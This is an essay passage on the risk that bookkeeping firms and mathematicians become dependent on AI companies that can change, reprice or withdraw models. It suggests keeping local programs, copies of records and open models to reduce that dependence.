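People who can't multiply without a calculator depend on calculators, but not on any one manufacturer. A manufacturer can't raise the price of a calculator someone already owns or change how it multiplies. A company that runs an AI model on its own computers can raise the price, alter the model or withdraw it. In August 2025, OpenAI removed its GPT-4o model from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5. After complaints, it restored GPT-4o for paying users within days.

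This matters even if suppliers aren't malicious. Doğan points out that AI companies have commercial aims, and that mathematicians never had reason to expect those aims to match their own. The medallists think AI's effect on mathematics will depend largely on who controls the technology. Cowen objects that they give no argument for this. But a supplier's decisions plainly affect a small firm that relies on it alone.

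How much a firm depends on an AI company varies with what it has bought. The duplicate-invoice program is ordinary code on the bookkeeper's computer, so it will keep running even if the company behind the coding tool closes. A mathematician can check a Lean proof without help from the company whose AI found it. But if an AI agent reconciles the accounts, the firm needs the AI company every month. It may therefore be better to ask the AI for a program that does the job than to have the AI do the job itself, provided someone can repair the program when a supplier changes the format of its invoices.

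Bookkeepers who practise by hand depend less on the tool, but that won't help if the only copy of their firm's records is on the supplier's servers. To depend less on the supplier, the firm can keep its own copies of its records, instructions and tests, and occasionally run last month's accounts through a rival system. It could also use an open model on its own computer, which nobody can withdraw, if the model is good enough for the work. The firm should ask which model a backup system runs on, because two products built on the same model may both stop working on the same day.
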